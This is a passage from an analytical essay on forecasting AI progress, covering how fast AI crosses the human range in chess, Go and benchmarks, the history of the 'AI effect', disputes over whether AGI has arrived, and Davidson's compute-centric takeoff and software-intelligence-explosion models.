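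OpenAI and Google have also measured horizons on tasks from their own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these with the horizons that benchmark scores imply for the same models, at an 80% success rate. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on September 1, benchmarks imply a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

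Some of that gap may be artificial. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from the ECI and is well beyond the range METR considered reliable at the time. Employees may also give AI impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses.

Crossing times depend most on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Thomas Kwa of METR predicted in 2025, in a comment on Ho's essay, that AI would find economically realistic tasks harder by a constant factor but improve on them at a similar rate. If so, a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, means real work trails the benchmarks by only a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but if Naam is right, benchmarks greatly understate how long the general crossing will take.

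### Questions that are easy for people

The bottom of the human range is also harder to pass than average scores suggest. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if they got it right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

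AI has passed the beginner's level at such questions only if an occasional right answer is enough. The lower figure matters more for a worker who has to repeat a simple task a hundred times a day. Under the weakest-domain rule, unreliable vision could limit a model's general level even after the model has surpassed every expert in mathematics.

### Yudkowsky's concession

Some of these results were already visible in 2025, when a social media user said Yudkowsky had been completely wrong to draw a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that the time involved was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

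In the online discussion that followed, several people thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much. They read the drawing as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, not about time. He replied that he really had been wrong about the time.

A former MIRI employee recalled that people there expected AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Scott Alexander once illustrated a "hard takeoff" with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. Williams recounts that Claude did help prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but that was four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

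Others argued that the drawing had not yet been fairly tested. Current models know far more than any person, and one participant suggested that this knowledge makes up for mediocre intelligence. Another doubted that AI could yet work as independently as even the worst professionals in many fields. If it can't, AI has not begun to cross from the village idiot to Einstein, and could still do so very quickly. The poor results on freelance projects give this reply some support. But the reply also makes the drawing useless for predicting the progress of any AI that exists, including models that now outperform nearly everyone at mathematics.

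One participant said that even another ten years, with two major breakthroughs and a slump in AI research along the way, would look almost like a vertical line on a graph. That is reasonable on the scale of AI's history, and even more so on the scale of evolution. But the difference between ten days and ten years matters a great deal to people who need time to test safety methods on weaker systems.

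### Comparison with the narrow crossings

A fair comparison has to start from the same human level, but the chess record starts with a beginner and the ECI comparison starts with an average person. Chess programs reached an average player's rating of about 1500 in the mid-1960s, so they took about 40 years to go from the level of an average player to that of the best.

| Domain or measure | From | To | Time |
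|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Average player, mid-1960s | Best human, 2006 | About 40 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained annotator, 2015 | 3 years |
| Technical benchmarks | Average person, December 2022 | Domain expert, May 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| Technical benchmarks | Average person, December 2022 | Top performer, October 2027 (forecast) | 4 years 10 months |
| Visual puzzles | Average person, first half of 2026 | Top performer, mid-2028 (forecast) | About 2 years |

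General-purpose models are crossing the human range on technical tests several times faster than AI crossed it in any of the board games. A forecaster who expected another 30-year crossing would have been badly wrong, and so would one who expected it to take three days, as AlphaGo Zero's training did. ImageNet would have been the best guide, perhaps because, like the technical tests, it was a set of questions with an answer key, and neural networks improved on it as researchers gave them more data and computing power.

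Like the ImageNet figure, these short times depend heavily on the start and end dates. They also apply to the kinds of question that developers can most easily train models to answer. Self-driving has improved much more slowly, and nobody has yet measured a full crossing of the human range in management, nursing or research judgement.

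## The AI effect

The AI effect, as *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines it, occurs when people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then change their minds when a machine succeeds. The paper contrasts it with the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people imagine intelligence where there is little or none. Alan Turing described something close to the AI effect in 1948, when he wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

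The AI effect can alter a forecaster's estimate of AI's general level, because it changes which narrow achievements count towards that level. It can't alter how long AI took to overtake humans in a narrow domain. Chess programs overtook every human in 2006, whether or not people still consider chess a sign of intelligence.

### Where the sayings come from

Writers usually illustrate the effect with a remark by Pamela McCorduck, Larry Tesler or John McCarthy. The three remarks make different claims, and some are better documented than others. O'Toole (2024) dates the known versions in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

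McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking".

Tesler's remark also reached print in 1979, when Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *CV*, on his website, Tesler says that he was misquoted and that he actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was mocking people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence and so must find another name for anything a machine or an animal can do.

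John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, is credited with saying that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more. Three well-known books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, cite a 2012 article for the remark. O'Toole traced it back only to a 2011 obituary, *John McCarthy*, by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer. Meyer says he heard McCarthy make the remark, so the attribution depends on his account alone. Anonymous versions such as "If it works, it isn't AI" had been in print since 1984.

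McCarthy's quip is about what people call a technology. Meyer's example is garbage collection, which automatically frees computer memory that a program no longer needs. It began as AI research and became an ordinary part of programming without anyone having to change their mind about intelligence. McCorduck and Tesler were talking about what counts as thinking, and their version of the AI effect is the one that affects forecasts.

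### Chess before and after Deep Blue

For centuries, people treated skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon as saying that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Claude Shannon was more careful, writing in 1950 that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to "further restrict" what they meant by thinking.

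Some did restrict it. Hofstadter, who had made Tesler's remark famous, became a good example of it in February 1996, when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov but lost the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, the Spokesman-Review's reprint of a *New York Times* article, quotes his reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had treated chess as a creative activity comparable to composing music. He now thought that a program could get around the need for deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He still believed that music and literature required a soul, and said it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

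Other experts didn't change their minds. The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything, and thought that a computer's victory mattered no more than a pocket calculator's skill at addition. He believed that human intelligence required consciousness. Simon said that Deep Blue was thinking, because it could recognise which lines of play were not worth pursuing. He had long held a similar view. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* quotes him as writing in 1995 that computers had been thinking for 35 years.

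Deep Blue won the rematch against Kasparov in May 1997. An AAAI workshop on the match, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), included papers entitled "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that a year earlier he had told his students to expect many more years of human superiority. He thought that Deep Blue had very little intelligence because it was so narrow. It could win at chess but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

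McDermott rejected a more popular argument, that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, whether in neurons or computer chips. If a grandmaster unconsciously compares the board with 10,000 remembered positions, we call the result insight because nobody sees the comparisons, but if a computer did the same thing, we could watch it laboriously check all 10,000.

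### Bias or learning

The term "AI effect" covers two reasons people give a task less weight as evidence of intelligence. They may be biased, and think less of chess because a machine has won at it. Or they may have learned from the machine's win that a program can play superb chess without any general ability. In 1950 nobody could be sure of that, and Shannon's readers could reasonably have expected the opposite.

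Checking whether a critic had set the standard beforehand can help show whether a complaint is an excuse. After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy complained that the program needed many millions of times as much computation as a human player. He had made nearly the same complaint in a draft written eight years earlier (McCarthy 1989), when another program, Deep Thought, had only just beaten its first grandmaster. He was also not hostile to the idea of a machine winning. In 1968 he bet the chess master David Levy that a computer would beat Levy within ten years, and he lost the bet.

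A second test is whether the winning method was useful for anything else. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing. Early programs tried to examine only promising moves, or to reject a move because a similar one had already failed. Programmers dropped both techniques because examining every move won more games. People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyse each separately. McCarthy thought this would let them play almost as well on a board four times as wide, where the programs of the time would be unable to look far ahead.

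Go partly supports McCarthy. Deep Blue's kind of search did not produce a champion at Go, and when AlphaGo succeeded nearly two decades later, it relied on neural networks that had learned to judge positions. But those networks did not need a hand-written procedure for dividing up the board, which McCarthy had considered essential. Ensmenger's history similarly concludes that decades of work on chess produced few fundamental insights. Chess therefore seems to have lost its standing in AI mostly because people learned from that work.

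McDermott's reply to the "blind search" argument suggests another test, which is whether the objection would apply to any machine. If someone would refuse to call a computer intelligent even after it had learned to do everything people can do, their real objection was never that it couldn't fold a shirt. Searle's requirement of consciousness is an objection of this kind. He can't be accused of moving the standard, but his standard has no bearing on how capable AI will be or when.

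Hofstadter is harder to classify because he may have had both a sound argument and a strong wish for it to be true. He admitted that he had been wrong and gave a good reason, but he moved straight on to music and literature and said how much he would hate to see AI master them too.

Sometimes an AI's success at a task changes our view of intelligence more than our view of the task. Clark (2026), in *Douglas Hofstadter, LLMs and self-referentiality*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the idea, which many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference. Language models learned to talk about themselves as a by-product of other abilities, without their designers having to build in self-reference. This success made the theory less credible without lowering people's opinion of the task.

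A skill can also lose prestige because tools have made it easy. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that calculators pushed arithmetic out of people's idea of intelligence and made it less common in intelligence tests, and that spellcheckers and search engines may be doing the same to spelling and general knowledge. This change applies to people as well as machines, so it is not obviously prejudice against machines, and it doesn't show that arithmetic was always mindless.

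### Experiments on how people react

Psychologists have looked for the bias directly. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the best-known studies, by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford. Santoro and Monin listed ten human attributes that AI shares to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that they considered distinctive to people, such as being moral, having a sense of humour and feeling love. The 200 people they surveyed rated humans as more capable on all 20, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

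In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also expected the AI group to rate the shared attributes lower, but it did not.

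Santoro and Monin tested other explanations in further experiments, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted, and found the same rise. In one experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce it. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they report nearly 5,000 participants across four experiments, all run before ChatGPT made language models famous.

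Santoro and Monin call their finding the AI effect, but it differs from the one McCorduck described, in which critics said that a task wasn't thinking after all. Participants who read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as the other participants did, but placed more weight on love, morality and personality. They were also rating what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent. The studies are good evidence that news about AI changes how people see themselves, but weak evidence that it makes them dismiss what AI has achieved.

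Other experiments come closer to showing that people mark down a machine's work because a machine did it. In *When AI Does the Work* (Milanova and Wang, 2026), 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people judged slogans for a public health campaign. The researchers randomly credited identical slogans to an AI or a human professional. Crediting the AI made the task seem less meaningful. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending humankind* that people saw less creative value in AI-made art, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. Neither study asked whether the work required intelligence.

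People don't always respond to AI by drawing a sharper line between themselves and machines. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, when a machine appears to have social and emotional abilities, people credit it with a somewhat humanlike mind and then judge actual humans to be less human. This effect reversed when the machine had abilities that no human could have.

These experiments make it plausible that bias influences the debate about AI, but they can't show that a particular expert was biased about a particular task. Showing that requires looking at what the expert said before the machine succeeded and at how the machine succeeded.

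### What each reading does to a forecast

Suppose that general capability consists of 50 equally important tasks, and that researchers have turned ten of these into contests between people and machines. AI has won nine of the contests, at a rate of one every five years, and has not mastered anything else. Three forecasters who agree on all this can still report very different levels of general capability:

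| What the forecaster counts | AI's general level now | Time left at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only tasks that AI has not yet mastered | 0% (0 of 41) | 205 years, with no visible progress until the end |
| Only the contests | 90% (9 of 10) | 5 years |
| All 50 tasks | 18% (9 of 50) | 205 years |

The first forecaster removes each task from the list once AI has mastered it, so the level stays at zero until AI masters the last task, then jumps to 100%. General AI would seem to arrive overnight even if AI had mastered one task every five years for 250 years. Anyone who dismisses every success will be surprised in this way, and may take the surprise as proof of a fast takeoff even though the jump came from how they counted.

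The second forecaster counts every past crossing in full but overlooks the tasks nobody has made into a contest. Researchers choose contests they think machines might soon win, so a list of famous contests will usually make AI look closer to general capability than it is.

The third forecaster's count is the most accurate, but the 205 years depend on AI continuing to master tasks one at a time. If the method that wins the next contest also works on the other 40 tasks, AI could master them all within a few years. A success like Deep Blue's at chess counts as one task out of 50 but is little evidence about the other 49. A success by a method that already works on many tasks is stronger evidence, though it also counts as only one task.

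### Mistaking one success for general intelligence

Early AI researchers often made the opposite mistake to McCorduck's critics. Open Philanthropy's review of old forecasts cites a 1957 talk in which Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. His chess prediction was off by 30 years. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989.

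If chess really had been the core of the human intellect, a champion chess program would have been close to general AI. Simon later said he had not foreseen that computers would reach the level of the best players through brute force rather than skilful selection of moves. He had assumed that a machine would need the abilities people use, and Mitchell's first-step fallacy rests on the same assumption.

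People make this assumption easily. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a 1944 experiment in which viewers interpreted even the random movements of flat geometric shapes as a human story. The paper argues that people explain the behaviour of an opaque technology by comparing it to themselves, the nearest example they have, and that AI experts do this too.

People can make the same error with intelligence tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models now score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go with a wider set of abilities, but the evidence for that link comes only from humans. A model can score well without having the other abilities that a high-scoring person usually has.

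### Whether general intelligence has arrived

Both mistakes appear in the current dispute about AGI. In 2026 OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived, relying on GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The test's designers disagreed. OpenAI can't fairly accuse them of the AI effect, because they had said at the test's launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI's claim is better supported than Simon's were, because the same model is also strong at mathematics and programming. But a score on small games with fixed rules can't establish how well the model would run a hospital ward.

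James Gleick, who writes about the history of science, took the opposite side in *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* (2025). He wrote that ChatGPT is "still just generating strings of words and phrases probabilistically", and quoted the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who call such models "synthetic text extruding machines". He argued that programmers can use ChatGPT to write code because its training text included large libraries of code, which it can copy and rearrange.

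Gleick's description of the mechanism is correct, but McDermott's reply to the critics of Deep Blue also applies here. A system that produced flawless legal advice and new physics one word at a time would also be generating words probabilistically. The claim about copying is more useful because evidence can count against it, and there is now some that does. Williams reports that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and it had no earlier proof to copy.

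Marcus makes a stronger case for the sceptics because his expectation that GPT-6 Astra will struggle with open-ended tasks is testable. So far, Epoch AI's trial of leading models on its own staff's work supports him.

Critics of Deep Blue were right in 1997 that its method was useless outside chess. The same argument does not work against language models, because one broadly trained model can write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games. Critics who treat each of these abilities as another narrow success like chess are applying an argument that fit a different kind of machine.

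Whether AI has general intelligence then depends largely on how demanding the definition is. The one that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel in spring 2026 requires a system to beat 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. No system is known to meet that definition, which predates GPT-6 Astra and so was not written to exclude it. If general intelligence only requires the ability to use information to pursue many kinds of goals in many settings, there is a good case that AI already has it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who define general intelligence in roughly this way, add that neither a high IQ score nor a few mistakes no person would make is enough to settle whether a system has it.

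## Crossing speed as an input to takeoff forecasts

A forecaster can estimate takeoff speed by asking how much of people's paid work AI could do, without settling what general intelligence is. Tom Davidson built a model this way in 2023. One of its inputs comes from Go, so the model gives some idea of how much a narrow domain can contribute to a numerical forecast.

### Distance divided by speed

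*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the time between AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. Cognitive tasks include any work people do with their brains, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, but not physical work such as lifting. AI counts as able to perform a task only if firms could profitably make the changes needed to use it within a year. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5% through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

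The model assumes that better AI comes from more training, which it measures in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. Better algorithms count as extra computation. If a new algorithm halves the training needed to reach some level of ability, every operation counts double. The total is called effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

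The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, which gives a simple formula:

takeoff time = gap in OOMs / OOMs gained per year

Effective compute is the product of three factors, so their yearly gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs) add up. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, puts the gains over the previous decade at 0.5 OOMs a year from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better algorithms, or 1 in total. The slides' forecast for takeoff is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, or 1.3 in total. Spending would grow more slowly as developers ran into limits on budgets and chips, but AI would speed up research on hardware and algorithms.

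| Case | Gap | Speed | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs a year | 6 months |
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs a year | 2.7 years, or about 3 |
| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs a year | 16 years |

The conservative takeoff is 32 times as long as the aggressive one. The gap accounts for a factor of eight and the crossing speed for a factor of four, so uncertainty about the gap matters more.

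Davidson also wrote a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, in which the speed changes as AI takes over more of the research. Across 10,000 runs with different inputs, the median takeoff took 2.9 years, and 80% took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept a median of three years but widened that range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

### What Go contributes

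Nobody can measure the gap directly, because AI that can do all cognitive tasks doesn't exist yet. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* therefore estimates it from several kinds of evidence, including how much extra training a program needs to cross the human range in one domain.

In Go, about 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Davidson reads from DeepMind's charts that each doubling of AlphaGo's training added roughly 300 to 700 points. Crossing the range therefore takes between 4 doublings (2,800 / 700) and 9.3 doublings (2,800 / 300). A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the gap in Go is 1.2 to 2.8 orders of magnitude, which the report rounds to between one and three.

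A forecaster who used Go alone, with the median speed of 1.3 OOMs a year, would predict a takeoff of 11 to 26 months. If the range began just below professional level, where people start to earn money from the game, it would span about 1,400 points and the predicted takeoff would be six to 13 months.

AI took over 30 years to cross the human range in Go. Davidson's figure is so different because it covers a single method, which DeepMind already had, and counts only the extra training that method needed. The 30 years include the decades before anyone invented that method, when programs improved slowly. The model therefore uses Go to estimate how much extra training it takes to cross the human range, rather than how long it takes, and gets the speed from the growth of AI training in general.

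Chess would have given a longer distance, about 8.5 OOMs on Thompson and colleagues' figures, which would take six and a half years to cross at the same speed. The comparison is loose because chess programs used their computing power to search for moves during a game, whereas Davidson counts the computing power used in training. But a forecaster who relied on a single game could get a very different answer by choosing another one.

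Davidson was aware that crossing times point the other way. His strongest case for a slow takeoff includes AI Impacts' finding that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts. This is a reason to doubt any model in which AI crosses it in most valuable work in under ten years. He suggests several ways to reconcile the two:

- The gap may be at the high end of his estimates, so that takeoff is slow after all.
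- Progress in the games may have been unusually slow, because it relied on older methods, investment grew slowly and AI did not help with the research.
- The range among people who earn a living from a skill may be much narrower than the range from beginner to champion.
- Ability may rise unusually steeply with scale within the human range, or AI may be hard to use for only part of a job. Either would make the gap narrower than it was in the games.

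Davidson left the matter open and called it a very important topic for further research. The second explanation now looks most convincing. General-purpose models trained with fast-growing budgets went from average to expert level on technical tests in about two and a half years. But those tests differ from most valuable work, so the first explanation could also be right.

### Evidence from several domains

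Among the direct estimates, Davidson gives the most weight to those based on differences between domains. One of these comes from Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of language benchmarks. He estimated that models would pass 90% on the first benchmark with about four or five orders of magnitude less training than they would need for the last. Davidson reduced this to three orders of magnitude, mainly because later training methods made better use of computing power. He then added two because jobs vary much more than language tests do, which gave him a best guess of five.

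Some kinds of training take far more computation than others. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, was about the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model but took around 10,000 times as much computation to train. If AI can learn some jobs only the way AlphaStar learned StarCraft, it could become able to do them much later than jobs it can learn from text.

Comparing human brain sizes suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain may add about 4.5 IQ points, so a tenfold increase, which takes about 24 such steps, would add about 110 points. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training compute, so two orders of magnitude more compute might take AI from very low human ability to very high. This estimate has the same weaknesses as Grace's calculation about brains and chess, and it also assumes that an AI's abilities rise together, as a person's do.

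| Evidence | Gap | Time at 1.3 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Go, intermediate amateur to best player | 1.2–2.8 OOMs | 0.9–2.2 years |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–3 OOMs | 1.5–2.3 years |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2.3 years |
| Differences between domains | About 5 OOMs | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's overall best guess | About 4 OOMs | 3.1 years |

Automating only part of a job is difficult, which is another reason to expect a smaller gap. Suppose each job uses 90 small tasks from a shared list of 100, and AI is no use in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. AI would then have little effect until it could do most of the tasks on the list, and soon afterwards it could do nearly every job completely. The 20% starting point would therefore come shortly before the end point.

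### The reviewer's objection

The external reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* wanted to measure the height difference across Moravec's landscape. The reviewer thought evidence from within one domain was the wrong kind for this and could be too high or too low. The reviewer also objected to averaging estimates that are really minimums, since the true value must be at least as large as the largest minimum. By this reasoning, the brain estimates should not lower the estimated gap below the five OOMs that the differences between domains suggest. The gap could exceed eight OOMs if tasks that need AlphaStar's kind of training also differ among themselves as much as language tasks do.

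Davidson already concedes much of this in his report. He calls the evidence from single domains a low-end estimate, especially for Go, which is just one game. He starts with about one OOM for Go and four for language models, and arrives at a best guess of five for this kind of evidence. Since five is higher than either figure, the increase must come from his beliefs about other domains, and Go hardly affects the result.

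The reviewer is right that a crossing in one domain can't show how far apart the domains are. The averaging is easier to defend, because the difficulty of automating part of a job is a reason to expect a smaller gap rather than another minimum. In any case, raising the overall gap from four orders of magnitude to five would lengthen takeoff by only about nine months at the median speed.

The reviewer's larger disagreement was with the assumption in Davidson's model that new algorithms only make training more efficient. Some new techniques, such as having a model reason in steps before it answers, might let AI do things that more training of the old kind would not. The reviewer therefore thought takeoff had a good chance of being much faster than Davidson predicted, but otherwise expected it to be slower. Models that reason in steps have since made rapid gains in mathematics and programming,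 but those gains have not extended evenly to other work.

### Why AI research matters most

Dividing the gap by the speed works only if the forecaster knows the average speed. AI can change that speed by doing AI research, so AI research matters more to takeoff than chess or medicine does. Davidson wrote in an online comment that automating AI research drives most of a takeoff in AI capabilities, because automation mainly speeds up progress in hardware and software.

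As a hypothetical example, suppose the gap is four OOMs, AI masters one domain with each OOM, and human researchers working alone need two years per OOM. The four domains would take eight years. Now suppose AI research is the first domain AI masters, and that research becomes twice as fast with each OOM from then on:

| Domain | AI research comes last | AI research comes first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years |
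| Second | 2 years | 1 year |
| Third | 2 years | 6 months |
| Fourth | 2 years | 3 months |
| Total | 8 years | 3 years 9 months |

The two columns are the same for the first two years. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first domain would expect the other three to take six more years, but if AI research came first, they would take only 21 months. In that case, each later domain would take less time than the one before, even though it needs just as much extra effective compute. Progress in chess and Go had no such feedback, because a stronger chess program did not help anyone write the next one.

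The reviewer asked whether AI would learn to do AI research early or late, and Davidson assumes it will do so somewhat earlier than it learns most other work. AI research involves a lot of programming, which computers can often check, and its benchmarks make progress easy to measure. AI companies also have a strong incentive to automate their own work. However, research needs deep understanding and creativity, which suggests a later date.

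In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report, Davidson expects AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy to speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 on conservative assumptions, or 1.8 if it can already do 40% of the research tasks. The factor rises as AI takes over more tasks. In the simulation with Davidson's best guesses, this feedback shortens takeoff from about 12 years to five.

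### How much AI research AI can do

Automating part of the research helps less than one might expect. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks and people move to the rest, the minimum speed-up in Davidson's model is

1 / (1 − x)

Automating half the tasks therefore doubles the pace of research, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. The speedup can be larger if AI's extra output on its own tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work. Under Davidson's best guess of how much it does, automating half the tasks could make research up to eight times as fast.

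Estimates of the share of AI research tasks that AI can do are rough. In 2025, a forecaster who updated Davidson's model guessed that the leading systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. The update also used newer figures from Epoch AI, which showed effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, or 1.08 OOMs, while the original model used 2.5-fold. These two changes moved the date when AI could do all cognitive tasks from about 2040 to about 2030. At 12-fold a year, AI would cross a gap of four OOMs in 3.7 years even if it did no research.

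More recent evidence suggests that AI's share has grown, especially in programming. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the annualised revenue of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. This shows that programmers find such agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster AI research has become. In surveys, Anthropic's researchers have claimed productivity gains of over 100%, but an experiment by METR found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

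AI is also much better at programming than at some other parts of research, such as designing new tests of AI. Those parts limit the pace of research, however fast the programming becomes.

### Progress in software alone

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines what happens after AI can do all of AI research. Eth and Davidson imagine that the number of chips stays fixed, so AI can improve only through better software. They expect that developers could soon run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

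Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. A simplified version of the argument shows which effect wins. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and suppose that twice the efficiency allows twice as many researchers. Each doubling of total research then takes

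2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. Davidson's 2023 report estimated r at about 1.25 from past data, which makes each doubling take 84% as long as the last. In that case, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into just over six times the length of the first. Real progress would reach some limit long before that, but it could be extremely fast until then. If r were 0.8 instead, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last and progress would slow down.

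To find out which is more realistic, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. By 2017, for example, image-recognition programs needed one eighteenth as much computing power to run as equally good programs had in 2012. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Such an explosion could produce far more advanced AI within months.

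This estimate comes from years when researchers also had growing computing power for their experiments. Some of the progress that the calculation attributes to people may have come from those extra experiments. If so, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing, which is the situation the argument is about.

### The case for bottlenecks

Eth and Davidson describe two main obstacles. The first is a shortage of computing power for experiments: a million AI researchers with enough chips for a thousand experiments would spend most of their time waiting. The second is that training a new model can take months, however quickly researchers find improvements.

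One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both could get faster over time. This helps, but a developer who wants a better model sooner has to split each efficiency gain between more effective compute and shorter training. If algorithms become four times as efficient, the developer can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, use four times the effective compute in the same time, or double the effective compute and halve the training time.

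Physical work could also slow progress. Davidson guesses that if AI could do all cognitive work in unlimited amounts, but nobody built any new machines, economic output would rise only about sixfold. Hardware research would speed up far more, perhaps a hundredfold, but companies would still have to make the chips. His model also leaves out training data. The supply of good data has not been doubling every one to three years, so a shortage could slow AI progress even while effective compute grows quickly.

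Delays between discovery and use matter most when progress is fastest. The reviewer pointed out that growth can become explosive only if these delays shrink towards zero. If every discovery takes at least a month to put to use, the cycle can't repeat more than once a month. In reply to a similar worry, Davidson says AI companies can use new systems in their own research without waiting for customers or, in most cases, regulators. He expects long delays in the wider economy. He suggests that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, but that firms would take about ten to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%, if the AI does what people want.

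Together, these obstacles make the shortest forecasts less likely to be right, though none of them rules out a fast takeoff. Most of them apply less to software research than to the rest of the economy. A forecaster who expects AI research to be automated early could therefore reasonably predict fast progress inside AI companies and slow change elsewhere.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its own model in December 2025. The model divides AI research into programming and research taste, which means choosing good directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will fully automate programming. It then simulates how long AI takes to match the best human researchers' taste and, after that, to reach superintelligence.

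The model also uses the human range as a unit of measurement. In the model, superintelligence is AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

The pace after that depends on whether better research taste leads to further improvements quickly enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, it doesn't in the median case, and each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations, each doubling is faster than the one before. More chips and better programming also help, so even a simulation without this acceleration can reach superintelligence. Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI will get from fully automated programming to superintelligence within a year,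 and a 60% chance within three.

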